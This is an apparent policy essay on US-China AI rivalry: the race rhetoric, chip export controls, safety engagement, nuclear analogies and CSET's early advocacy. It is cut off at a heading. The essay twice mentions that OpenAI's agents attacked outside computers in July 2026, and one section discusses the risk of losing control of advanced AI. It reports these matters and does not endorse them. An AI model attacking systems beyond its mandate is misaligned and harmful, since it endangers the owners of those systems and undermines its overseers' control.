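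Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race, argued in 2025 that the story of a race to a "decisive strategic advantage", in which whoever builds AGI first will dominate permanently, is a "dangerous fiction". He thinks the story is dangerous partly because it could become self-fulfilling, according to the same article, whose writer has worked with him on a paper about the tech industry's use of the idea. The evidence on Chinese plans and spending supports the claim that the story is wrong about Beijing. His warning that it could become self-fulfilling is about what might happen, and one remark at a conference does little to confirm it.

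Some AI safety researchers object when writers treat "China" as a single actor. A writer may say that China is getting around chip controls when a smuggler resells processors, a company buys chips just under the legal limit and a ministry subsidises factories. Each of these has different aims. The researchers fear that readers who picture one opponent with one plan will see conflict as inevitable and overlook agreements that would help both countries. The shorthand can be defended, because Chinese companies answer to their government, which could redirect them in a crisis. But it accounts for part of the dispute over Helberg's claim. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, so the claim fits some Chinese companies, but the commissioners had no evidence that it fitted the Chinese state.

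Defenders of competitive work reply that China would pursue leadership in AI whatever Americans said, and that its 2017 plan set off much of the American talk of a race. They can also point out that Beijing would still see how much American companies are spending on data centres if Americans softened their language. Nor did the talk stop Joe Biden and Xi from agreeing in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But critics worry about pushing Beijing from wanting to lead the world in AI applications by 2030 to a crash programme to build AGI first, which is a much more dangerous goal.

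### Controls confirm Chinese suspicions and speed up Chinese chipmaking

The United States justifies its chip controls on military grounds, but Chinese officials have reasons to suspect a broader aim. According to the Atlantic Council, Gina Raimondo, whose Commerce Department introduced the controls, said in December 2023 that the United States was a couple of years ahead of China and "we cannot let them catch up". The Cairo Review describes the controls as an attempt to undermine China's chip industry and cut its companies off from advanced AI hardware. In March 2023, five months after the first controls, China's State Council said that foreign "containment" made it necessary to speed up technological self-reliance.

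Critics say that the controls have had the effect this statement implies. One source that supports them is USCC, the commission that called for an AGI race. It writes that the controls, together with China's own ambitions in AI, have "spurred" China's chip industry to develop more rapidly, with significant extra spending and experiments. USCC also reports that Huawei lost access to the licensed version of Google's Android operating system after the United States restricted its supplies in May 2019, and that Western critics dismissed its replacement as a copy. Five years later, Huawei's system was running on more than 900 million devices, and the company was preparing a version with no Android code.

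Chinese self-sufficiency in chips matters to catastrophic risk because export controls stop giving Washington leverage once China makes enough of its own. Some analysts add that Beijing would sign a deal only if it were close to parity with the United States. A government that sees the controls as an attempt to hold it down also has little reason to tell Washington when one of its AI systems misbehaves.

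Graylin and Rosenwasser add that restrictions encourage Chinese companies to build cheap models and give them away. They report that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, went from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to models from many developers. The figures reflect the choices of its users, who often choose on price, and do not show that the restrictions caused the change. If the restrictions did contribute, the consequence for safety is serious, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

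Graylin and Rosenwasser describe what happened when Washington extended controls from chips to AI models. On 12 June 2026 BIS ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, because someone might have found a way past their safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model and advertised it as free of borders. Z.ai cannot have trained the model in a day, so the order affected at most the timing and marketing of the release. The Commerce Department later reversed the ban on one of the models, but Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign customers had already learned that their access to American AI could end suddenly.

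History supports Feith's view, described in the previous section, that China would have wanted its own chips even without the controls. China set targets for home-grown technology in 2006, and in 2015 it aimed to supply 40 per cent of its own mobile phone chips. The Atlantic Council memo describes self-reliance as a long-standing focus of Chinese strategy. The controls could still have sped up this effort, since companies that can buy Nvidia's chips have less reason to use inferior Chinese ones.

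Beijing's reluctance to let its companies buy the H200 is a problem for both critics and supporters of export controls. If the controls did push China toward self-sufficiency, lifting them has not reversed that, so critics can't promise that relaxing them now would reduce the risk. Supporters also can't assume that the United States can cut off and restore chip sales at will during negotiations.

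### The China threat helps to defeat safety rules

Safety laws usually slow companies down, so a company that opposes one can argue that China will not slow down. Mark Zuckerberg made a version of this argument in 2018, when he told the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The AI Now Institute found similar rhetoric in debates on antitrust and data privacy, which have little to do with catastrophic risk.

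The clearest case concerning advanced AI is the opposition to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the AI race with China, and the group's chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan. Helberg's claim also has a precedent. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, according to a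 New Yorker report cited by Transformer.

These examples show that companies often use the argument, but they don't show how often it works. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. A narrower California law on frontier AI safety has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in 2027. Concern for national security can also lead to restrictions, as it did for Anthropic in June.

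China does regulate AI. Companies there must pass a security assessment and file their models with the internet regulator before offering them to the public, and more than 700 generative models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry, but American safety advocates should not claim more than that. According to USCC, companies must submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model will refuse to answer, and about half of these concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A model could pass such a review and still pose a risk of loss of control.

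It is harder to say how much responsibility a China specialist bears for this. Designing chip controls does not mean arguing against safety laws, and Amodei supports both controls and mandatory testing before release. People also invoke China to argue against the controls. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, said that winning the race meant having the world run on American technology, and Nvidia argues on similar grounds that it should be free to export. Samm Sacks calls it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". A specialist's careful estimate of Chinese capabilities may therefore be used in an advertisement against a safety bill without the specialist having any say.

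### If nobody can control the AI, winning does not help

Most arguments for staying ahead of China assume that whoever builds very powerful AI will decide what it does. If the builder cannot control it, building it in the United States protects nobody. Lovely notes that no reliable method exists for making an AGI serve its creators' interests, and that the commission called for a race without a plan for control.

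Some illustrative numbers show when racing would still make sense. Count a loss of control as 100 units of harm, whoever causes it, and an AI that China controls as *k* units. An AI that the United States controls counts as zero. Suppose that without a race the first developer has a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and that the United States has a 60 per cent chance of being first. Racing raises these chances to 15 and 80 per cent. The expected harm is then:

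- without a race: 10 + (0.9 × 0.4 × *k*) = 10 + 0.36*k*
- with a race: 15 + (0.85 × 0.2 × *k*) = 15 + 0.17*k*

The expected harm is the same with or without a race when *k* is about 26. Someone who thinks Chinese control of powerful AI would be half as bad as a loss of control (*k* = 50) should want to race, because racing lowers the expected harm from 28 to 23.5. Someone who thinks it would be a fifth as bad (*k* = 20) should not, because racing raises the harm from 17.2 to 18.4. Many disagreements between hawkish and cooperative specialists depend on how bad Chinese control would be compared with a loss of control, how much a race would add to the danger, and how much it would improve the American chance of being first.

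If AI is difficult but possible to control, it matters who is ahead, because a careful developer is more likely to manage it than a careless one. If a loss of control were certain, which few people believe, it would make no difference who came first, and a race would only bring the disaster forward. Supporters of competition usually assume that the careful developers are American. The public record gives this assumption limited support, since OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers in July 2026, though Chinese companies may disclose less when something goes wrong.

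Gwern asks what the United States would do after winning the race to AGI, even if its AI stayed under control. Suppose it builds AGI a year or two before China does. China would then know that AGI is possible, have some idea how to build it and have every reason to hurry. The United States could sabotage Chinese laboratories, threaten to bomb them, sell China access to the technology, or do nothing and have a year of rapid economic growth before the Chinese systems arrive. Gwern thinks that people who want a race have not chosen among these options, and that asking the AI for a plan does not count as having one.

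Amodei and Salib propose using a lead over China to do safety work or trading it for an agreement. Either option requires a government willing to stop competing while it is winning. In 2024 the commissioners explained how Congress should fund a race to AGI, but not what the United States should do after winning it.

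## The case for doing both at once

Some China specialists want the United States to restrict Chinese AI and keep its advantage in chips while cooperating with China on dangers that threaten both countries. They suggest two ways to organise this work. Some organisations could work on controls while others meet Chinese scientists, so that the scientists deal with people who had no part in the restrictions. Alternatively, the same officials could handle both, which would let them weigh a concession on chips against a promise on safety.

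Whether doing both kinds of work reduces risk more than doing one depends on how much each weakens the other. Suppose, for illustration, that controls alone would remove 10 units of risk and engagement alone would remove 8. Suppose also that controls make engagement a quarter less effective, because Chinese scientists trust Americans less, and that engagement makes controls a tenth less effective, because some shared knowledge helps Chinese developers do more with fewer chips. Doing both then removes 9 + 6 = 15 units. If engagement instead lost three quarters of its effect and controls lost three tenths, doing both would remove only 7 + 2 = 9 units, and controls alone would be better. If controls raise the risk, as the critics in the previous section believe, engagement alone is best.

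### Zilan Qian and the word "safety"

Zilan Qian, a programme associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, thinks American researchers lose trust by how they talk about export controls. Her essay *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"* prompted a reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, from an analyst who works on the controls. According to the reply, she argues that export controls are not AI safety, and that Americans who confuse the two offend the Chinese counterparts they hope to work with on other dangers. She describes AI researchers who shared their work on export controls with Chinese nationals or assumed that those people supported it. She asks why anyone would expect a person from China to help with such research, and explains the mistake with the phrase "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on their position. In *Bridge or Border*, Qian also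 argues that forcing scientists to choose between the United States and China will leave the world less able to withstand shared threats.

The analyst agrees that these blunders happen and do harm, but blames them on researchers who forget that controls also determine who keeps the technology. The analyst still keeps the "AI safety" label, since a policy can make the world safer and leave one country worse off, and would even extend it to human rights abuses by the people who use AI. That would make Qian's problem worse, because Chinese officials would hear talk of safety as criticism of their government.

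A supporter of controls would give up very little by following Qian's advice. They can stop describing chip rules as safety work in meetings with Chinese scientists without weakening the rules, and the reply praises her practical suggestions. The harder question is whether the controls themselves ruin engagement, whatever anyone calls them. The analyst thinks they hamper it only slightly. Western and Chinese experts made some progress on safety frameworks while the controls were in force, and Chinese developers and officials have their own reasons to worry about advanced AI. The analyst finds it condescending to assume that China would do nothing about safety without Western help. But if Chinese developers would take precautions anyway, engagement adds less than its supporters hope, and harming it matters less.

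The Chinese reception of Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 gives mixed support to Qian's warning. The day after he published it, AI Era, an influential account on the Chinese platform WeChat, summarized it faithfully and called him "gentle and elegant", according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). So his support for chip controls did not stop Chinese readers from taking his fears about AI seriously. But the Americans in Qian's anecdotes wanted sympathy or help with the controls themselves, which is a bigger request than reading an essay. Chinese officials also responded much less favorably to his call for a slowdown in September.

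Helen Toner gives a different reason to think that the chip controls damage trust less than AI safety researchers often assume. In September 2025, when she was interim executive director of CSET, she told 80,000 Hours that Beijing had expected since at least 2015 that the United States would cut off its access to technology. American action against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei during Trump's first term confirmed this expectation. She calls the size of the controls' effect on relations an open question. If she is right, dropping the controls would recover only part of the lost trust.

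The analyst ranks controls combined with engagement first, controls alone second and engagement alone third. The ranking rests mainly on the essay's comparison with nuclear weapons, where the analyst thinks that stopping the spread of bombs, even without cooperation on reactor safety, beats relying on diplomacy. Specialists who work on cooperation can object that the bargain that stopped the spread included help with civilian nuclear power for governments that promised not to build bombs. So the nuclear case is better evidence for the combination than for ranking controls alone above engagement alone.

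The analyst proposes replacing chip sales with monitored rentals of compute to reduce the harm to engagement, but expects Beijing to find monitored access insulting. The analyst also doubts that limiting Chinese frontier models is necessary yet, because current models seem well short of dangerous. That judgement has become harder to defend since OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers in July 2026, though the best Chinese models are behind OpenAI's.

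Chris McGuire, who worked on the export controls in Biden's White House, sees some merit in renting computing power to Chinese companies. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, he said that a government can cut off a Chinese company's access to an American cloud immediately, whereas a halt to chip exports takes a few years to have an effect. The host, Sebastian Mallaby, asked how anyone could cut off the right accounts without knowing which were Chinese. McGuire conceded that it was complicated and said he now regarded cloud access as a loophole because AI had become so capable. The US government took the same view in November 2026, when it restricted remote access.

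### Separate organisations

The analyst's main answer to the loss of trust is that different organizations usually handle controls and engagement. The US government and RAND work on controls, while Concordia AI and METR, an American nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, lead on engagement. Chinese scientists who would never believe that an export control analyst meant well may still come to trust METR.

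The track-two dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University shows that a separate channel can survive the controls. It began in October 2019, three years before the first controls on AI chips, and participants were still publishing together after the Trump administration had declared a race. Brookings' *AI Risks from Non-State Actors* collects essays from both delegations on whether the two governments could coordinate against terrorists and other private groups that misuse AI. Xiao (2026), one of the Chinese organisers, is deputy director of CISS, the Tsinghua center. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao writes that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. An article on the CISS website describes AI safety as one of the few areas where constructive engagement is still possible, but calls for a change of mindset in Washington.

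In practice, the same organisation may do both kinds of work. RAND is on the analyst's list as a place that works on controls, yet its *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) makes a case for engagement. A Chinese professor who looks up an American visitor's employer may find a paper on chip smuggling next to one on dialogue. Separating the two kinds of work also limits the people who do the engaging. They can't offer to ease a rule they have no part in writing, so their Chinese counterparts learn little from them about what Washington would accept.

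### The same people on both tasks

Sihao Huang argued for controls and cooperation together in mid-2024, when he was a fellow at RAND working on semiconductor policy. Huang was born in Guangzhou and had spent the previous academic year doing research in Beijing. He described AI competition to 80,000 Hours as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would prefer to be careful but each rushes because it can't trust the other to wait. He saw three ways out:

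- The United States can stay so far ahead that there is no race, which is where he thought export controls helped.
- The two governments can coordinate. They can link AI to other issues on which each wants something, and develop technical means of checking that both keep their promises.
- The United States can convince China that coming second would not be a disaster, by making credible commitments to share the benefits of AI.

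Huang said that the controls had already let the United States slow its own AI development and regulate it without worrying about China. But Washington planned hardly any regulation of AI in 2025 and companies kept accelerating, which gives his claim little support. His first and third ways out also conflict, because a country that withholds chips from China today will struggle to persuade Beijing that it would share something much more valuable later.

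American officials were already working on both competition and cooperation when the US and China held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the American delegation was led by Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, who later joined Anthropic, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Chinese foreign ministry's account, reported by Geopolitechs, lists the same two men opposite Yang Tao, the head of the ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

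McGuire was deputy senior director in the same part of the council staff. He says that his directorate covered semiconductors and AI, and that he spent much of his time on the "protect" side of China policy, which includes export controls. The office that sent a leader to Geneva was therefore also the White House office for chip controls. Chhabra probably dealt with both, given his post, but his title alone doesn't show which rules he worked on. The evidence on Center is weaker, because an envoy for emerging technology may have had no part in the controls. Officials from the Commerce Department, which issues the controls, also attended.

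McGuire had also negotiated nuclear arms control with Russia, so he was not hostile to agreements when he came to the chip rules. Mallaby put to him the strongest objection to doing both. He argued that in 2022 Washington could have treated the spread of AI to terrorists and rogue states as the main danger and recruited China to help contain it, but that depriving China of chips had made that partnership impossible. On a recent trip to China, Mallaby had found academics and company leaders seriously debating how to keep AI in line with human intentions.

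McGuire replied that his colleagues had considered joint management and rejected it as "profoundly more risky" than a large American lead. They also doubted that China would cooperate in good faith. He said Chinese officials see arms control as a tactic the United States used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War. But he thinks narrower deals are possible "while in fierce competition", because no government wants an AI model in circulation that makes biological weapons easy to build. China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, more than two decades after other countries agreed to it.

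McGuire and Mallaby therefore disagree about what China needs in return for cooperating. Washington can withhold chips and still get Beijing's help in keeping dangerous models from terrorists if Beijing will give that help out of self-interest, but not if Beijing asks for chips or equal status first. Mallaby's conversations with academics and executives who care about AI safety don't settle this, because those people don't set the government's terms.

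The second Trump administration has also given both jobs to the same people, this time through trade policy. In September 2026 the two countries held an AI dialogue during their eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that days later, during Xi's state visit, they agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who has spoken for Washington on both subjects, said in New York on 10 November that the two countries had to reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

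His own department was involved in that month's chip rule, which took effect on the day the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen was due to end. Trump was to meet Xi at the summit. So Washington restricted Chinese access to rented chips and discussed AI safety with Beijing within the same few weeks, which shows that a government can do both at once, at least for a while.

Combining the two jobs has its own risks. If AI talks are part of trade negotiations, they may stop when a tariff dispute gets worse. Toner told 80,000 Hours that the United States usually wants to talk more than China does, and that Beijing uses this to ask for something in return. If the same officials handle AI talks and chip licences, the licences are an obvious thing for Beijing to ask for. Supporters of the leverage argument would welcome that request, provided the officials knew what they wanted in exchange.

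### What the controls are for

Toner doubts that they know. She supports some controls, but says there has been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about their goal. American officials first justified them by citing the Chinese military and human rights abuses. She finds this odd, because drones use small onboard chips, and recognising faces or voices does not take the huge clusters the controls aim at. Officials then said the controls would keep China from building very advanced AI, which she considers the most sensible justification. By 2025 David Sacks was defining victory as market share, which means selling more chips to China.

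She thinks Washington could shift its goals so easily because "China bad" was one of the few things politicians agreed on. They could support any measure that seemed to hurt China without saying how they would know whether it had worked. Washington's goals were no clearer in June 2026, when BIS cut foreigners off from Anthropic's most capable models. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) aired the complaint that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes let the chips used to make them go to China.

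Combining export controls with talks requires a clear goal. If the goal is to limit very large training runs in China, Washington could offer to ease the controls once China accepts a limit that inspectors can check. If the goal is market share, Washington gets what it wants whenever Nvidia makes a sale, so it has nothing to bargain for.

Toner would start with controls on the machines that make chips. She judges a control by what the other country will do instead. Controlling light bulbs would be pointless because buyers can get them anywhere, but only one Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Denying these to China keeps it dependent on American chips and, in her view, does little to antagonise it. That would make machinery the natural thing to control for someone who also wants engagement. However, the United States restricted chips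 and machinery together in October 2022, so it is hard to tell which restriction Beijing resented more. Toner adds that the government has enforced the machinery rules badly while politicians argued about chips.

Toner also rejects nuclear non-proliferation, the comparison behind the reply to Qian, as the model for preventing the misuse of AI. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes two goals. A government might try to limit the most advanced systems at any given time, whose training costs keep rising. Or it might try to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, out of the wrong hands. The second goal gets harder every year, because the cost of reproducing an ability falls quickly once someone has achieved it. An ability that needs a world-class cluster often needs only a good laptop a couple of years later.

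She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start by monitoring enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Limits on AI would likewise become more intrusive and less effective. She proposes using the delay between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its spread as an "adaptation buffer" to stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring and secure power grids.

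Her argument is compatible with chip controls. They can't stop someone from running a small model at home, but they can reduce the number of organisations able to build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. She also thinks that features built into chips might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on advanced AI. By her reasoning, controls and an agreement can work together if both concern the largest systems, but controls that try to keep a particular ability out of China for good will fail and damage trust.

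### What the United States shared with its nuclear rivals

Supporters of doing both often cite the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. It protects against theft and against an officer who decides to launch without orders. According to RAND, the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union, its main rival, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States. McGuire describes the exchange more modestly as "some quiet cooperation", and Huang says only that the United States attempted to share such locks. Huang also cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the two countries worked on ways to check each other's nuclear activities, and American help after the Chernobyl reactor accident.

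Sharing worked where experts from both countries already knew one another. American and Soviet specialists had a history of contact. The United States had much less contact with China and Pakistan, which RAND says impeded cooperation even though circumstances otherwise tended to favour it. American officials also feared that a more secure arsenal would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could raise the overall risk. RAND concludes that American experts should meet Chinese ones now, even without ambitious goals, because officials can't create such relationships in a crisis. This is the best historical argument against postponing engagement until the American lead is secure.

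The comparison fails first because methods for making AI safer often make it more useful as well, whereas a lock makes a bomb safer without making it more powerful, and the Soviet Union already had the bomb. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model toward answers that people rate highly. The same method can teach a model to respect freedom or to repeat Communist Party doctrine. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can also be used to train a model to help with them. Research on the inner workings of models has, in a few cases, inspired more efficient designs, which are particularly valuable to Chinese developers because they are short of chips. In such cases, safety cooperation gives China some of the capability that export controls are meant to withhold.

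RAND accepts that Chinese researchers may discover most of these things anyway, but thinks that even a few months' delay could matter if AI progress becomes much faster.

The Americans also had a working lock to share. No equivalent exists yet for AI more capable than people, so American and Chinese researchers would have to invent one together, which involves more contact and more leakage than handing over a finished device. Nuclear weapons stay in the hands of governments, while users can strip the safeguards out of open-weight models, the best of which, McGuire says, come from China. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear controls also depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for training the largest models, but a finished model is a file that can be copied.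 AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector.

RAND recommends that American experts avoid technical cooperation because of the danger of leaks, and instead discuss how organisations manage risk. Suitable subjects include risk management frameworks, "red lines" that mark when a model's behaviour calls for serious concern, and how to run a safety institute. The United States might learn more than it teaches on some of these subjects. When RAND published its advice, all three Chinese AI regulations in force required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing how to do it.

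The dialogue that Bessent described in November 2026 goes partly beyond this advice. A channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents is the kind of cooperation that RAND considers low in risk. But Bessent also expects the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Describing who signs off on a test reveals little, while handing over the test itself could help a Chinese laboratory improve the ability it measures. American negotiators would have to judge each exchange separately, and for that they need people who understand both the tests and what a Chinese developer could do with them.

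## Did safety-motivated analysts drift toward hawkish work?

Some of the first people in Washington to argue for export controls on chipmaking also worried that AI could cause a catastrophe. Several had links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to find the most effective ways to do good and that supplied people and money to early AI policy work. By 2024, critics inside and outside the movement were asking whether its policy experts had become hawks, who favour pressure on China and American advantage over accommodation.

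### What would show a drift

A drift toward hawkish work could happen in three ways. Analysts might change their minds, they might change jobs, or their employers might start hiring people who were already hawkish.

Showing that an analyst changed their mind would require dated statements by the same person, such as an article against controls in 2018 and another in favour of them in 2022. An analyst who wrote nothing about China before 2019 may have held the same view all along. Career records would show job changes, such as a dialogue organiser going to work on chip rules, but people sometimes take a job because it is the one on offer, so a move alone doesn't reveal what they think. An institution can also become more hawkish through hiring, even if nobody there changes their mind. Evidence of this would come from staff lists and recruits' earlier publications.

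Analysts can also seem to drift when the people around them change their views. Someone who supported narrow controls in 2019 and still supports them will look more hawkish if their old friends have since come to oppose anything that resembles a race.

CSET, the Georgetown think tank, has left the fullest public record because it publishes its advice to the government and its main funder publicly explained why it funded the center.

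### How CSET began

Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism that now calls itself Coefficient Giving, launched CSET with a grant of $55 million over five years. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant for the foundation, announced it on 28 February 2019 in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence, Policy Comes to Georgetown* quotes the founding director, Jason Matheny, as saying that demand for analysis of AI policy had grown much faster than the supply.

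In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy worried about one kind of hawkishness, "the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority," which it thought could make accidents and arms races much more dangerous. It agreed with Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, that national security officials often focus too much on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents. It hoped that well-informed advisers would make officials more careful. The risks it listed for the grant included CSET prompting the government to regulate AI too early and Matheny leaving. It did not list the risk that critics later raised, that CSET would make American policy toward China more confrontational.

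Matheny left for the White House in 2021. Open Philanthropy had written that it would need to reconsider its support if he left, but it gave CSET $8 million in January 2021 and another $38.92 million that August. Its three grants to CSET total about $102 million. By July 2022 the centre had more than 50 full-time staff, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*.

CSET hired people with national security careers from the beginning. Matheny had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Of the seven founding colleagues whom the foundation profiled, four had held national security posts in government, including William Hannas, a former senior China analyst at the CIA. But a security career doesn't make someone a hawk. Michael Sulmeyer, also one of the four, had worked at the Pentagon on arms control and on keeping relations with Russia and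 China stable. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then spent nine months in Beijing studying Mandarin and the Chinese AI industry.

Toner was still at CSET in 2025, as interim executive director. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), she said that she comes from the AI safety community but that most of her team is not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming soon and will change everything. So although CSET's funding came from people who feared AI catastrophes, much of its staff had other reasons for working there. When these analysts argue for chip controls, they have not drifted away from AI safety, because it was not what brought them to CSET.

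Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, thinks the funders weren't considering the risks of China's rapid progress in AI until Matheny, whom they trusted, persuaded them to pay for a group to study it. If he is right, a change of mind happened earlier, and among the funders. Schneider had spent years making a similar case, and people had asked him whether saying such things would speed up the race. The foundation's own account gives his theory little support. It mentions China only in the staff biographies, and much of its argument for the grant is about accidents and arms races.

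### Support for controls from the first month

Matheny asked for export controls seven weeks before CSET opened to the public. In November 2018 the Commerce Department issued an advance notice of proposed rulemaking (ANPRM), inviting comments on whether to restrict exports of emerging technologies, including AI. He replied on 10 January 2019 in a letter titled *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019).

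He warned of substantial risks to national and global security if democracies lost their lead in AI, and recommended controls on the equipment that makes AI chips. A small number of companies in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and a few other democracies made nearly all of this equipment. The latest lithography machine cost $120 million, so nobody was likely to smuggle one unnoticed.

Matheny opposed controls on the chips themselves because he expected China to respond by making its own. His example was China's Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. After Washington stopped Intel from supplying processors, Chinese engineers used their own design, and the machine was the fastest in the world for two years. Intel lost sales worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Matheny dates the ban to 2016, though the news article he cites is from April 2015. Critics of chip controls now make the same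 argument about Huawei. Matheny also opposed controls on most AI software, partly because they would discourage the foreign researchers American laboratories depend on. He made an exception for products that help governments censor or monitor their citizens.

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, also wrote about export controls. In August 2019, *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (Leung, Fischer and Dafoe) discussed them as part of the question of how America might keep its technological advantage as China rose.

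CSET was also publishing advice on cooperation. In December 2019, Imbrie and Kania's brief *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* proposed safety and security measures that rival powers might find feasible and mutually useful. CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI* brought the argument to a wider audience when Defense One (2020) published it on 28 January. It begins with an armed drone that strays into another country's waters. Because militaries tend to assume the worst about each other, it suggests adding AI safety to existing US talks with China and Russia on cybersecurity and nuclear weapons.

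Carrick Flynn's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) came out the following month and repeated much of Matheny's letter, including the warning about democracies losing their lead. His advice on chips was slightly different. Matheny had said chip controls were likely to be counterproductive, whereas Flynn called chips "not yet a promising target" and thought controls on them could work if controls on chipmaking equipment came first. He thanked Matheny, Toner and Andrew Imbrie, among others, for comments and discussion. The analysts who wrote about dialogue and those who wrote about controls were colleagues and discussed each other's work.

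Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), by Jacob Davis, describes the later steps and is critical of everyone involved. In September 2020 Matheny asked the House Budget Committee for "multilateral export controls" on chipmaking equipment. In March 2021 Saif Khan, a CSET analyst, told the Senate that controls would help democracies lead in advanced chips. He also advised the United States to look for ways to work with its competitors, including China, to "avoid races to the bottom". Davis finds this combination paradoxical, but people who want to work on both competition and cooperation hold the same position.

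Matheny also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired. The commissioners wanted controls to protect the American and allied advantage in hardware, especially in chipmaking equipment, as the lawyer Hdeel Abdelhady notes. In their final report of March 2021, the month of Khan's testimony, they set the goal of keeping the United States at least two generations ahead of China in advanced microelectronics. Davis quotes this goal but dates it to 2019, when the commissioners published only an interim report. The goal therefore can't support the date in Davis's claim that longtermists had influenced policy on controls since at least 2019, though Matheny's letter shows that he was arguing for equipment controls by then.

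Between 2019 and 2021, Matheny, Flynn and Khan all supported some controls, and none of them had publicly opposed controls on equipment before supporting them. This counts against the idea that safety-minded analysts arrived in Washington as doves and became hawkish later. Chips are the closest thing to an exception. Matheny advised against restricting them in 2019, but in October 2022 the US government restricted both chips and equipment. He may have changed his mind about chips, or he may have thought, like Flynn, that controlling them made sense once equipment was controlled too. The documents don't show which, or whether he agreed with the final rule.

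The career moves point the same way.

| Person | Move | Earlier position or experience |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | CSET to the White House, 2021, then to RAND | Had asked for equipment controls in 2019 and 2020 |
| Saif Khan | CSET to the National Security Council, April 2021 | Had argued for semiconductor controls in several papers and before the Senate |
| Kevin Wolf | Joined CSET as a senior fellow, February 2022 | Had overseen export controls at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017 |
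| Chris McGuire | Arms control to chip controls, within government | Had negotiated with Russia on nuclear weapons |

Matheny and Khan already held their views before they moved into more powerful jobs. Wolf went from export policy to a think tank that worked on export policy. Of the four, only McGuire moved from cooperative to competitive work, and his earlier negotiations were with Russia.

The small group that discussed these questions included people who chose cooperative work. Khan co-wrote *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the tools that the US government could use to shape AI. *AI Policy Levers* thanks Matheny, Flynn, Toner and Muehlhauser for their comments, and also thanks Jeffrey Ding, the translator behind the ChinAI newsletter, and Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI.

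### Jacobin's charges

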